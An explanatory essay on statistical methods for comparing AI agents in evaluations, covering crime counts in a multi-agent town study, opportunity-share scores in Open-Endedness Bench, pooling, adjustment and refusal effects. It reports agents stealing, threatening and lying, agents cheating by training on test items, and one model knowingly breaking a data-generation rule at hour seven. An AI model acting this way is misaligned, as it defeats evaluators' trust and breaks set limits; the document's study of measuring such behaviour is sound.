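On the first evening in the Grok town, an agent called Blackbox punched another called Anchor, and Anchor punched back within the same minute. About an hour later, another agent, Flora, threatened Anchor and then stole its credits, and Anchor threatened Flora in return. Akkil and colleagues report that such chains of retaliation continued for the rest of the run.

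The crime count for that evening includes both punches. But the second adds little evidence that Grok agents are violent, because it probably would not have happened without the first. Similarly, the 683 crimes in the Gemini town are not independent observations of Gemini.

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose that each crime provokes m others on average, where m is less than 1, and that each of those can provoke more. One unprovoked crime then leads to

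1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m)

crimes in total, including itself. That is 5 crimes if m is 0.8 and 10 if m is 0.9. Two towns whose agents start equally many quarrels could therefore differ twofold in crime because one group is slightly quicker to retaliate.

Clustering also makes a total less reliable. If the 683 crimes were independent and occurred at a steady rate, totals from repeated runs would typically differ from their average by about 26, the square root of 683. If each crime instead provoked an average of 0.8 others (m = 0.8), with the number following a Poisson distribution, about 137 of the 683 would be unprovoked and the typical difference would be about 131, five times as large. The 0.8 is only an illustration, but any retaliation makes totals vary more.

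In the deception results, the classifier flagged 29 lies in the Claude town, the 18 confirmed ones and 11 that belonged to experiments the agents had openly set up. Akkil and colleagues estimate that the 29 came from about six episodes, because an agent that made the same claim to five others received five flags. They conclude that the number of flags per action is a fairer comparison than the raw count. But dividing by actions does not correct for the repetition, because five copies of one lie still count five times and barely change a denominator of several thousand actions. Counting episodes would correct for it, although someone would have to decide where one episode ends and the next begins.

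### The Claude agents in the mixed town

The study's best-known finding depends on a single cluster. Emergence AI reports that Claude agents were peaceful in their own town but turned to intimidation and theft in the mixed one, and suggests that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers.

The evidence is three acts by one Claude agent, Kade. The mixed town's Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. On day 10, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. Only the two thefts are crimes under the official definition, which doesn't count threats. The other Claude agent, Lovely, committed no crimes.

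Kade took 1,826 actions in the Claude town and 4,122 in the mixed town, where it committed three offences. At the same rate per action, it would have committed 1.3 offences on average in the Claude town, with a 26% chance of committing none. That calculation treats the three offences as independent. If the quarrel with Flora counts as one event, the chance of none rises to 64%. Kade's clean record in the Claude town is therefore consistent with an unchanged tendency to offend, though the clean records of the nine other agents there make the contrast between the towns somewhat stronger.

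A more basic difference is that nobody in the Claude town burned down Kade's home. Kade may have been willing to retaliate there all along but never had cause to. Akkil and colleagues call the change normative drift, meaning that an agent's behaviour shifts towards the norms of those around it. Retaliation against one arsonist is a narrower explanation that fits the facts equally well.

Grok agents, by contrast, broke the rules less often in the mixed town, in 0.4% of their actions compared with 4.6% in their own town. Akkil and colleagues think better-behaved neighbours restrained them. Fewer neighbours may also have hit back. Both explanations support their wider conclusion that a crime count describes a whole population of agents and not just the model behind them.

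A cleaner test would give every town the same provocation. Emergence AI came closer to this with a second version in September 2026. *AI模拟实验现失控行为*, a Chinese news report by 杨, says the researchers ran seven identical worlds for 16 days and introduced shocks such as phishing attacks and disinformation.

### One representative run per town

Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times but published figures from one representative run of each. They say the numbers varied between runs but each town's general character stayed the same, and they make no statistical claims about how the models rank.

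Consistency across runs matters more than the totals. If the Claude town was orderly every time and the Gemini town violent every time, the difference between them is unlikely to be an accident of one run. The published figures give much less support to the claim that the Gemini town is worse than the mixed one, let alone twice as bad. The team must already have the total for every run, which would show how much the numbers vary.

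Differences within the mixed town suggest that the variation could be large. Of its three Gemini agents, Flora committed 114 crimes, Mira 102 and Anchor only 3, even though Anchor's role description encouraged physical confrontations. Activity does not explain the gap, since crimes made up 7.8% of Flora's actions, 3.1% of Mira's and 0.6% of Anchor's, a thirteenfold range. If Flora and Mira had made a few different choices in the first week, the mixed town might have had a small fraction of its crimes.

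The published counts also disagree. Emergence AI reports 352 crimes for the mixed town, but the breakdown by agent in the paper adds up to 237, even though that breakdown includes at least one threat. It lists 28 arsons by Flora, while another passage in the same paper gives 56. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reported 204 crimes for Grok instead of 183. These discrepancies don't affect the contrast with Claude's zero, but they are large enough to matter when ranking the other towns by exact totals.

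### Why a deployer might still want the total

A company that runs ten agents for 15 days has to deal with every fire and every theft, however many harmless actions the agents also take. The total number of events measures that burden, which is not always visible in a rate per action. In the mixed town, Flora's crime rate per action was two and a half times Mira's, but Mira was more active and did almost as much damage. Horizon, an agent running on GPT-5-mini, broke the rules in 2.0% of its actions, about two-thirds of Mira's rate, but committed 4 crimes compared with Mira's 102.

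Totals are also hard to manipulate. An agent can lower its crime rate per action by taking many trivial actions, but it can lower its total only by committing fewer crimes. To count crimes, evaluators need only define the crime, while to calculate a rate per opportunity they must also agree on what an opportunity is. A total also makes no adjustment for the extra opportunities an agent has if it seeks them out.

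A total measures harm only if the events are about equally harmful, and in Emergence World they were not. About two-thirds of the 237 offences in the mixed town's breakdown were punches or threats, 55 were arsons and 24 were thefts. Someone who thinks arson is ten times as bad as a punch should weight the events accordingly before adding them up. A deployer also needs some measure of what the agents achieved. GPT-5-mini's agents committed only two crimes, but they also cast no votes, published 12 posts in total and were dead within a week.

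The deployer's total also depends on what happens after a collapse. If the deployer restarted the Grok town every time its agents died, and crimes continued at 183 every four days, the total after 15 days would be about 686, almost exactly as many as in the Gemini town. The total would stay at 183 if the deployer left the town without agents for the last eleven days.

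## The view that only the share of opportunities taken should count

People who hold this view compare AI systems by the share of opportunities each one took and disregard how many opportunities it had. For example, restarting the Grok town would not in itself change the share of times an agent there hit back when another agent hit it.

*Open-Endedness Bench* applies this idea to AI agents that do research. Its developers, at ARA Lab, took logs of 119 runs that others had already done on 12 tasks. They scored how each agent formed ideas, tested them and responded to the results, without considering how well the run turned out. In 91 of the runs, an agent had ten hours on one powerful chip to train a small language model for a particular test. In another 20, agents improved chip designs, and in the other 8 they tried to beat a record for training a model quickly.

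### From a log to a list of opportunities

Each step in a log contains something the agent did, what came back, and any notes the agent wrote about its reasoning. Turning those steps into opportunities takes five stages:

1. A program converts the log to a standard format. It labels each step by whether the agent was acting on the thing it was studying, working on its own files or submitting a result, and it records any rules of the task that the log omits.
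2. A language model, called the judge, reads the log five steps at a time. It picks out actions, such as checks and revisions, and statements, such as beliefs, predictions and questions. It must quote the log word for word each time, and a program discards any item whose quotation does not appear there.
3. The judge answers closed questions that connect these items, such as whether a certain check tests a certain prediction. It answers each question three times, and the majority decides.
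4. A program links the statements to the actions that tested them. Every statement starts as untested and becomes supported or contradicted as results come in.
5. A program lists the situations that called for a particular response and marks those in which the agent gave it.

The score is then the share taken, opportunities taken divided by opportunities offered.

Suppose an agent expects a lower learning rate to help, and its own experiment contradicts that expectation. The agent now has an opportunity to revise the idea. It takes the opportunity if it repairs the idea and a later run with the change works, or if it states why the idea failed. Writing "that did not work" and moving on counts as a miss. If the agent traces the bad result to a broken run, the program doesn't count an opportunity.

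The developers group such measures into four scores. The evidence score covers whether the agent's beliefs rest on results it has seen. The experiment score covers whether its experiments answer questions it has written down. The revision score covers what it does with contradicted ideas. The fourth score covers reward hacking, which means raising the test result by cheating instead of doing the task. Each score is a plain average of its measures, and the developers never combine the four.

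### Why three out of three gets no score

In one run the developers work through, the agent made 59 checks, and 33 of them changed the standing of something it had written down. It also launched 62 experiments, and it read and judged the results of 30 without later withdrawing the verdict. The experiment score is 0.52, the average of the two shares, 0.56 and 0.48. Evidence also contradicted three of the agent's ideas, and the agent dealt with all three. It still gets no revision score, because a measure needs at least five opportunities to be included in the average. The developers report the 3 out of 3 only as a raw count.

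Agents that take very different shares of their opportunities can all have a perfect record over three. The exact 95% confidence interval, the range of true shares that the result does not rule out at that level, runs from about 0.29 to 1. Its lower end is the share p for which p³ = 0.025, so an agent that takes only 29% of its opportunities would still take three in a row about one time in 40.

The usual textbook error bar hides this uncertainty. For a share s of n opportunities, it is

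s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n)

which has no width when s is 1. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated small benchmarks and found that such error bars are generally too narrow. Even with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either the Wilson interval, an approximation that behaves better in small samples, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every true share as equally likely. For 3 out of 3, the Wilson interval runs from 0.44 to 1 and the Bayesian one from 0.40 to 0.99. Both are narrower than the exact interval, but neither can separate a mediocre agent from an excellent one.

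*Open-Endedness Bench* also attaches an interval to each score. A program repeatedly draws a value for each measure based on that measure's counts, averages the values and reports the spread of the averages. The drawing method matters most for perfect records. Resampling five successes out of five always produces five out of five, which suggests certainty, although the exact interval runs from 0.48 to 1. Bowyer and colleagues found that resampling performed poorly on small samples in general.

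Five is also a low minimum. Hospitals monitor hand hygiene with the same rule, dividing the number of times staff clean their hands by the number of moments that call for it. Park, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Appropriate number of observations for determining hand hygiene compliance among healthcare workers*, calculated how many moments an observer must watch. Five observations estimate how often staff use the full recommended technique to within about 30 percentage points at 90% confidence. Estimating it to within 10 points at 95% confidence takes 92. The number needed also depends on the share itself. For hand cleaning of any kind, a 10-point margin at 95% confidence takes 32 observations for nurses, who cleaned their hands at 91% of the moments, but 90 for doctors, who did so at 62%. The World Health Organization advises watching at least 200 moments per ward.

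A fixed floor can also make a score jump. Suppose an agent takes 30 of 60 opportunities on one measure and 4 of 4 on the other. Its score is 0.50, because the second measure is below the floor and is left out of the average. If the agent then takes a fifth opportunity on the second measure, that measure enters the average at 1.00 with the same weight as the first, and the score rises to 0.75.

### How well the scores hold up

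*Open-Endedness Bench* checked its cheating measure against the rulings of outside auditors, who had decided for 90 of the 91 model-training runs whether the agent had trained on test items or used a forbidden model. The auditors found cheating in 11 runs, and the measure flagged 10 of them. It missed the other because the log did not include the script that prepared the training data.

The method also flagged 13 other runs, at least 12 of which the auditors had cleared. These flags may still be correct, because the method's rules also forbid practices such as rerunning a recipe with different random seeds and keeping the best result, but the auditors' rulings can't confirm them. The comparison is good evidence that the method catches the most blatant cheating, but much weaker evidence that an agent it flags has cheated.

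The auditors may not be fully independent either. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark that supplied these runs, uses a language model to audit code and training data, and warns that this auditor may accuse honest agents or miss dishonest ones. If the runs scored here were audited the same way, the 10 out of 11 partly measures agreement between two language models, which could miss the same things.

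When the same judge scored a log twice, the two scores differed by a median of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. When a different judge model rescored 12 chip-design logs, the median difference was 0.08. Revision scores were much less stable, changing by 0.16 on average when the same log was rescored. The average difference in revision between two agent models was 0.25, so a good part of an apparent gap in revision could come from the judge.

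Small denominators help explain this. Rescoring typically added or removed one taken opportunity. The measure with the most opportunities had a median of 64 per run, so a change of one moves the share by less than 0.02. For a measure with five opportunities, the same change moves the share by 0.20.

Two runs of the same model on the same task differed by 0.12 on the evidence score, nearly as much as the 0.15 between different models. The contrast was clearer for experiments, where runs of the same model differed by 0.14 and different models differed by 0.23.

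The best support for using shares comes from a separate part of the project, in which the developers measured six working habits, such as whether an agent states a hypothesis before testing it. They calculated five of the six as shares of opportunities. For every habit, the model explained more of the variation between runs than the task did, with medians of 43% for the model and 7% for the task. Some of the 43% would arise by chance, since shuffling the model names still left a median of about 16%. Even so, models appear to keep these habits from task to task, as an evaluator comparing shares from different circumstances would hope.

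Counting only the share of opportunities taken gives an agent credit for reading and judging a result even if its judgement is wrong. In the chip-design runs, only 29% of the experiments that agents called improvements beat the run's best result so far, about the same as the 31% among experiments on which agents gave no verdict. A high experiment score in those runs would therefore not show that an agent reads its results correctly. The rule also gives easy and hard opportunities equal weight, which evaluators can try to correct by statistical adjustment.

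The share of opportunities taken also gives no credit for creating them. Of the statistics on agents' actions that the developers compared with outcomes, the best predictor of a run's rank was the number of new ideas the agent first tested in the second half of the run, which had a correlation of +0.53 with rank. Dividing this count by the number of steps lost useful information, and the correlation fell to +0.36. Longer runs did not explain the difference in any simple way, because the number of steps was almost unrelated to rank.

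### Agents that write little

Abstention leaves gaps in the results, and the gaps depend on how the agents behave. The scores for the six models on the model-training tasks show this:

| Model | Runs | Experiment score | Revision score | Runs with a revision score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12 | 0.08 | None | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 10 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 | 12 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 12 |
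| GPT-5.5 | 12 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 12 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 12 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 6 |

Claude Opus 5 has by far the lowest experiment score, 0.08, but the highest evidence score of the six, 0.78. The developers say this is because some models' logs omit their reasoning. Every launched experiment counts as an opportunity, whether or not the agent writes about it, so an agent that draws conclusions without writing them down appears to miss most of its opportunities. Revision opportunities come only from ideas that the agent wrote down, so an agent that writes little has few of them, and the evaluator gives no revision score. The developers acknowledge that they cannot distinguish reasoning that an agent left out of the log from reasoning that it never did, so the 0.08 may reflect what the agent logged more than how it did the research.

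The revision scores are hard to compare even where they exist. GPT-5.6 has the lowest score, but it is the only model with a score for every run. GPT-5.5 appears to lead it by 0.13, based only on the five runs in which evidence contradicted at least five of its ideas. Its other seven runs have no scores, and an average of 0.34 on those would eliminate the lead. Claude Fable 5's 0.60 comes from a single run.

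An agent that knew the rules could also avoid writing down risky ideas. The developers anticipated this and argue that the agent's experiments still count as opportunities for the experiment score. That penalises silence overall, but it doesn't restore the missing revision opportunities. None of the 119 runs tests this defence, because none of the agents knew about the scoring system.

### Cheating as an exception

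The developers do not score cheating as a share. They count the instances in a run, k, and the score is

1/(1 + k)

A run with no cheating scores 1, a run with one instance of cheating scores 0.5, and a run with two scores 0.33. The reason given for not dividing the instances by the number of actions is that a single instance would then barely affect the score of a long run. An agent that cheated once in 1,000 actions would score 0.999, but training once on the test answers can make the final result worthless even if every other step was honest.

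This is a good argument for an evaluator deciding whether to trust a particular run, but it works less well for comparing how strongly agents tend to cheat, because a longer run gives an agent more time to do it. Suppose an agent cheats at random, once every ten hours on average. If μ is the expected number of instances in a run and they follow a Poisson distribution, the average score is

(1 − e^(−μ))/μ

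That gives 0.88 for runs of 2.5 hours and 0.63 for runs of ten hours, although the agent's tendency to cheat is the same.

Agents do differ this much in how long they work. In the trials by Rank and colleagues, each agent could work for ten hours, but two models typically stopped within two or three. Another model, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, noted after about two and a half hours that it was not allowed to generate training data through OpenAI's interface. After several failed attempts at training, it generated data that way anyway at about hour seven. If it had stopped at hour five, that run would not have included this violation.

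An agent also needs an opportunity to cheat, and some tasks offer more than others. *Open-Endedness Bench* flagged 10 of 14 runs on a function-calling task, in which the trained model must write correct commands for software tools, but none of 15 on a competition mathematics task. Rank and colleagues had already found a likely reason. The public data for the function-calling test includes a subset labelled "train" that contains the test questions, so an agent could break the rules just by believing the label. Nearly every model attempted every task here, which keeps the comparison between models fairly even. In an open-ended trial where agents choose their own work, an agent that happened to choose function calling could look far less honest than one that chose mathematics.

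Another odd effect of the formula is that each further instance of cheating in the same run lowers the score by less than the one before. An agent that cheats ten times in one run and never in the next averages 0.55, which is better than the 0.50 for an agent that cheats once in each. Something like this seems to have happened in the real scores. On the five tasks where any agent cheated, Kimi K3 averaged 0.8 instances per run and Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.4, but their overall cheating scores are both 0.83.

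An evaluator could score cheating as a share by listing the opportunities to cheat in each task and counting how many the agent took. The list would probably be incomplete, since agents find opportunities that nobody planned. It is simpler to publish the instances of cheating with the task and the running time, so that readers can see how much opportunity each agent had.

### Abstaining or borrowing from the average

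Statisticians who advised the US health programme Medicare faced the problem of small samples on a much larger scale. A hospital that treats two heart attack patients can only have an observed death rate of 0%, 50% or 100%. In *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance*, Ash, Fienberg and colleagues (2012) note that the national rate was about 16% and that any hospital's true rate was very likely between 5% and 25%. They describe three options for such hospitals: withhold the figure, publish it as observed with a warning, or pull it towards an average.

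Pulling small samples towards an average is called partial pooling or shrinkage. The standard version for shares is the beta-binomial model. It assumes that the systems' true shares vary around an average m, following a bell-like or flatter curve called a beta distribution, and that each system takes its opportunities at its own true rate. The best estimate for one system is then

pooled score = (taken + κm)/(offered + κ)

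where κ works like a number of imaginary extra opportunities, taken at the average rate. *Shrinkage estimation of rate statistics* (2018) applies the formula to crime rates in towns, and *DIAG* (2026) uses it to estimate, from small counts, how often questions on a mathematics topic yield usable training data for a language model.

Suppose the average share is 0.5 and κ is 10:

| Opportunities taken | Raw share | With a floor of five | Pooled score |
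|---|---|---|---|
| 48 of 60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 4 of 4 | 1.00 | No score | 0.64 |
| 3 of 3 | 1.00 | No score | 0.62 |
| None offered | None | No score | 0.50 |

With a minimum of five opportunities, an agent that took 5 of 5 ranks above one that took 48 of 60. Pooling reverses the order, because 60 opportunities are much better evidence than five. It also removes the sudden jump between four and five. Ash and colleagues point out that the evaluator doesn't need to choose a minimum count either. The agent that took 3 of 3 gets a usable estimate, with a 95% interval from 0.35 to 0.85. Under the same assumptions, it has an 81% chance of really being better than average.

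Pooling also tends to improve predictions. *Development and validation of risk-adjusted quality indicators for the long-term outcome*, a study of sepsis care in German hospitals, cites earlier research in which pooled rates predicted hospitals' future performance better than conventional estimates did.

The result depends on κ, which reflects how much the systems' true shares vary. In this example, a κ of 10 means that true shares typically differ from the average by about 0.15. If they typically differed by only 0.05, κ would be 99, and an agent with 3 out of 3 would score 0.51 instead of 0.62. Medicare could estimate the variation from more than 4,000 hospitals, but an evaluator with six models has little data for such an estimate, so a guess at κ would largely determine the scores of the models with the fewest opportunities.

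Hospitals objected that pooling hides how small hospitals perform, since it reports nearly all of them as close to average. Ash and colleagues replied that most of the hidden variation was noise. They were more concerned that pulling small hospitals towards the national average could make them look better than they were, because earlier research had found that hospitals treating fewer patients tended to provide worse care. One remedy is to pull each hospital towards the average for similar hospitals, but the committee warned that low volume can itself be a result of poor care. It wanted further study before Medicare used volume in this way.

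AI agents present the same difficulty if those that offer few opportunities also behave differently. Pooling would give Claude Opus 5 a revision score based entirely on other models' results, which would place it somewhere in the middle of a ranking. Abstention is better in that case because there is no evidence about the model. For a model with three or four opportunities, pooling is better if the evaluator also publishes the counts and the interval, because it uses evidence that abstention discards.

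An evaluator can also use data from sources other than rival systems. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) models repeated trials of a single AI system across many tasks, so that its performance can be estimated from few trials. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) similarly pools across clusters of feedback to estimate the quality of a language model's answers. In an open-ended trial, an evaluator using this approach would pull the estimate for a run with three opportunities towards the results of the same model's other runs. This would be possible for GPT-5.5, which has five scored runs, but not for Claude Opus 5 unless its unscored runs contained some opportunities, though too few to reach the floor.

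## The view that scores should be adjusted for the events each system met

Pooling steadies the score of a system that met few events, but it doesn't correct for a system having met easier events than its rivals. Statistical adjustment is meant to do that, and it is routine in other fields. Some hospitals treat sicker patients than others, so medical researchers adjust each hospital's results for the severity of its patients' illnesses. A bank has repayment records only for the loans it granted, and since the 1970s economists have had methods for estimating how rejected applicants would have repaid. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) argues that developers can likewise frame many of their central decisions about language models as questions of cause and effect.

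The evaluator has to state the quantity being estimated, including which mix of events the comparison refers to, and the assumptions under which it can be estimated from the data.

### How a total can reverse a comparison

Suppose two agents each meet 100 supplier failures in an open-ended trial. A failure is easy if another wholesaler can deliver the next day, and hard if nobody can deliver for a week.

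| | Easy events | Hard events | All events | Equal shares of easy and hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 81 of 90 (90%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 84% | 60% |
| Agent B | 19 of 20 (95%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 51% | 67.5% |

A's overall share is 33 points higher, yet B did better on both kinds of failure. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. A leads overall only because 90 of its failures were easy, compared with 20 of B's.

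The last column shows the simplest correction, standardisation. The evaluator chooses a reference mix of events and calculates how often each agent would succeed on it:

standardised share = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Here p₁ is the agent's success rate on the first type of event and w₁ is that type's share of the reference mix. With equal shares, A gets half of 90% plus half of 30%, or 60%.

The scores change with the mix of easy and hard failures. On the mix that A met, A scores 84% and B would score 89.5%. On the mix that B met, A would score 42% and B scores 51%. B leads on every mix because it did better on both types of failure. If A were better at hard failures and B at easy ones, the choice of mix could decide which agent scores higher. A company choosing between the agents should therefore use the mix it expects in its own business.

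B's adjusted lead of 7.5 points is also much less certain than A's raw lead of 33 points, because A's result on hard failures is based on only ten events. If A had recovered from five of them instead of three, it would be ahead by 70% to 67.5%. The 95% interval for B's lead runs from roughly −9 to +24 points. The adjustment gives good reason to disregard A's raw lead, but little evidence that B is better.

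### Weighting, matching and doubly robust estimation

Real supplier failures differ in many ways, such as the stock left on the shelves, the season and the number of other sellers, so a table with a column for every combination of these would be mostly empty. Evaluators can instead record a description X of each event, which system met it, and whether that system succeeded (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0).

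Inverse-probability weighting gives more weight to the kinds of event that a system seldom met. Let e(X) be the probability that an event with description X was one of A's, and let N be the number of events that the two agents met in total. Then

estimate for A = (1/N) × the sum of Y/e(X) over the events A met

In the example, A met 90 of the 110 easy failures, so e is 0.82 and each one it met counts as 1.22 events. It met 10 of the 90 hard failures, so e is 0.11 and each one it met counts as 9 events. A's 81 easy successes become 99 and its 3 hard successes become 27, which makes 126 out of 200, or 63%. The same calculation gives B 70%. Standardising to the combined mix of all 200 events would give the same scores.

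The adjustment makes A's score less precise, since three hard recoveries now supply 27 of its 126 weighted successes. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. For A it is about 42, so its 100 events carry roughly as much information as 42 equally weighted ones.

Matching pairs each event that one system met with a similar event that the other met, and averages the differences:

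estimated difference = (1/n) × the sum of (Y for B − Y for A) over the n pairs

If the evaluator uses each event only once, the example yields 20 easy pairs and 10 hard pairs, leaving 140 of the 200 events unused. At the agents' observed rates, B would lead by about 77% to 70% on these pairs. Readers can inspect the pairs and judge whether the events were alike, which is harder to do with weights, but the result describes only the paired events.

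Doubly robust estimation combines weighting with a model that predicts success. Let m(X) be the predicted chance that A succeeds at an event with description X, and let D be 1 for events that A met and 0 for the others. Then

estimate for A = (1/N) × the sum over all events of [m(X) + D × (Y − m(X))/e(X)]

The evaluator predicts A's result on all 200 events and corrects the average using the weighted prediction errors on the events A met. The estimate is sound if either the predictions or the probabilities of A meeting each event are right. Suppose the prediction model ignores difficulty and gives A an 84% chance of success on every event. It predicts 5.4 too few successes on the easy events A met and 5.4 too many on the hard ones. After weighting, these errors become 6.6 too few and 48.6 too many. The difference, 42 successes over 200 events, lowers the estimate by 21 points to the correct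 63%. Now suppose the predictions are right, at 90% and 30%, but the evaluator wrongly thinks A had a 50% chance of meeting every event. The errors within each type add up to zero, so the estimate is still 63%.

The protection does not extend to small samples. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) compared ways of estimating how well 20 language models summarise news articles. The doubly robust correction reduced the typical error of a method based on usage logs from 0.048 to 0.039, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a method based only on a small randomised experiment, it nearly doubled the error, from 0.084 to 0.161. The 20 models shared the experiment equally, so the correction multiplied each model's results, and the noise in them, by 20.

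### Events that only one system met

All these methods depend on overlap. If A had met no hard failures, e would be zero for them and the weights would be undefined. A's success rate on hard failures could be anything from 0% to 100%, so its score on an even mix could range from 45% to 95%. A prediction model would still produce a figure, but only by extrapolating from easy failures.

Very small probabilities also cause trouble, because they produce very large weights. A common remedy is trimming, in which the evaluator drops events whose probability falls outside a range such as 0.1 to 0.9. The hard failures in the example have a probability of 0.11, just inside this range. If A had met eight of them instead of ten, the probability would have been 0.09, and trimming would have removed every hard failure from the comparison. The result would be more reliable but would apply only to easy failures,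 and a reader who missed that would misunderstand it.

Poor overlap between the events that systems meet is likely in open-ended trials, where agents settle into habits. For example, a CoffeeBench roaster that buys only from the reliable farm meets too few late shipments for evaluators to compare its handling of them with that of a roaster that buys from the other farm. Evaluators can at least publish how often each system met each type of event, so that readers can see which comparisons have enough data.

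### Differences that nobody recorded

Adjustment can correct only for factors the evaluator has recorded. Suppose most of A's hard failures fell in a holiday week, when wholesalers were slow to answer, and the evaluator did not record the date. The holiday would be an unmeasured confounder, something that affects both which system meets an event and how well the system does. A's 30% would partly reflect the holiday, and more data of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

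Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested how badly such an adjustment can fail, using a simulation in which a hidden factor closely tied to the outcome helped decide which cases entered the data. Intervals from an ordinary set of neural networks were meant to contain the true value 90% of the time, but for the kinds of case that seldom entered the data, they did so 64% of the time. Weighting by the exact selection probabilities, which an evaluator would never know in practice, lowered this to 43% because it gave the most influence to the cases that the hidden factor had distorted most.

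The Heckman correction, a method from economics, models selection and outcome together and estimates how strongly the unmeasured influences on the two are related. In the same simulation, it raised the figure to 89% when it had an instrument, which is a variable that affects which cases enter the data but not the outcome. Without an instrument, the figure was 40%. Howe also applied the correction to public tables of AI benchmark results, where researchers choose which scores to report and no instrument was available. In 8 of 13 attempts, the estimated relationship reached its mathematical limit, a standard sign that the method has failed.

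In a simulated shop, the random seed that determines which shipments arrive late might serve as an instrumental variable, since it changes the events an agent meets without changing the agent. Real deployments seldom have a source of variation so clearly independent of the agent.

Evaluators who can't rule out a hidden difference can calculate how large it would have to be to overturn their result. This is sensitivity analysis. In the version that the statistician Paul Rosenbaum developed for matched pairs, the evaluator looks at the pairs in which only one system succeeded. If A and B are really equally good, each such pair contains one event that either agent would have handled and one that neither would have. All that matters is which agent got which. Without hidden differences, B gets the manageable event half the time. With a hidden difference that multiplies the odds by up to Γ (gamma),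 it could get that event with a probability as high as

Γ/(1 + Γ)

Suppose there are 20 such pairs and B succeeded in 15. If Γ is 1, meaning no hidden difference, equally good agents would produce a result at least this favourable to B about 2% of the time. If Γ is 1.2, they could do so 5% of the time, the usual threshold for statistical significance. A hidden advantage of only 20% in the odds could therefore undo the finding. If B had succeeded in the same proportion of 100 pairs, Γ would have to reach about 2 to undo it. A finding that can be undone at a low Γ may therefore reflect a fragile comparison or just a small number of pairs.

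### What users do after a refusal

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, applied these methods to chat logs to find out whether a model's refusal makes users less likely to continue a conversation. A simple comparison would be misleading because models mostly refuse risky requests, and people who make such requests tend to leave early whatever the answer.

Kireyev's solution relies on randomness in how language models choose their words, so the same model may refuse a request in one conversation and fulfil it in another. One request, for a cartoon episode in which a character hypnotises her cousin, appears word for word in ten conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which refused nine times and complied once. If the requests are alike, luck partly determined which users were refused.

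The estimand is the average effect of a refusal on the conversations in which one occurred:

effect = average of Y(refused) − Y(answered), over the refused conversations

Y is 1 if the user sent another message after the model's first reply and 0 otherwise. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same conversation, so Kireyev had to estimate what would have happened if the model had answered. Each request is described by 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning and by a moderation program's score for how objectionable it is. The comparison includes only requests that scored above a low threshold, which Kireyev calls risky. Kireyev produced four estimates for each model, two by matching and two by doubly robust estimation, one of them with trimming.

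The data came from two public chat logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M came from a demonstration site where people chose from a list of models, and WildChat came from a free chatbot that served OpenAI's models. The two logs yielded 19 combinations of model and log, covering 15 models. Kireyev reported a main result for a combination only if it had at least 500 refusals, an effective sample size of at least 100 and a 95% interval no more than 12 percentage points wide.

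Across the 13 combinations that passed, the estimated effect on the share of users who continued ranged from a 17.4-point fall for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to an 8.2-point rise for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Seven showed a clear fall, and the other six were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Adjustment changed some results greatly. Users of Koala-13b, an early open model, continued 21 points less often after a refusal, but the adjusted difference was only 3 points.

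Five of the six excluded combinations had too few refusals. The sixth, Llama-2-13b-chat, had 1,608 but failed on overlap. It refused 68% of its risky requests, and nearly half of its risky requests were of a kind it refused more than 90% of the time, so it had answered few similar requests. Its estimated fall was 24.5 points, with an interval 23 points wide, and trimming reduced the estimate to 18 points. The strictest models can therefore be the hardest to assess, although a company worried about excessive refusals would most want to know about them.

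Some of the results that passed are imprecise. The intervals checked against the 12-point limit were calculated as if conversations were independent, but many conversations came from the same people. Kireyev allowed for this where the logs made it possible, and 4 of the 13 intervals were then wider than 12 points. The one for GPT-3.5 Turbo ran from −5.9 to +22.2.

The apparent rise in continued engagement after GPT-3.5 Turbo refused a request also shows how an unrecorded trait of users, in this case determination, can distort a comparison. After a refusal, 41% of the next messages were empty, a trick that made the model try again, and most of the others repeated or escalated the request. When Kireyev matched only conversations from different users, the rise shrank to 1.9 points. The extra messages came from determined users resubmitting refused requests, so counting them as continued engagement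 makes refusal look better than it was.

For 6 of the 13 combinations, a hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of refusal to overturn the finding in at least one of the matched comparisons, which is fairly reassuring. The effects are still specific to the people in the logs. For example, the same version of GPT-4o lost 7.6 points in general traffic but 2.9 in a sample selected for risky requests.

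The logs run from April 2023 to July 2025, and most of the models in them are old. The newest is GPT-4.1 mini. *RAW* also measures how users behave rather than what a model can do, and a refusal that ends a conversation may still have been correct. Its method depends on many people having sent nearly identical requests to the same model. Agents in an open-ended trial rarely face the same situation twice, so evaluators who copied the method would usually find far fewer good matches.

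### Unequal exposure on a single site

Kireyev's tables also contain a striking case of unequal exposure. Both models below were available on the LMSYS site.

| | Claude-1 | Vicuna-33b |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 13,260 | 22,685 |
| Risky first requests | 759 (5.7%) | 7,754 (34.2%) |
| Risky requests refused | 375 | 600 |
| Refusals of risky requests per 100 conversations | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Share of risky requests refused | 49% | 8% |

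When given risky requests, Claude-1 refused about six times as often as the other model, but an evaluator who counted these refusals over an equal number of conversations would conclude that the two models were about equally cautious. Even comparing the share of risky requests each model refused may not be fair, because the threshold for "risky" is low and one model's risky requests could have been much worse than the other's. Standardising by moderation score would help.

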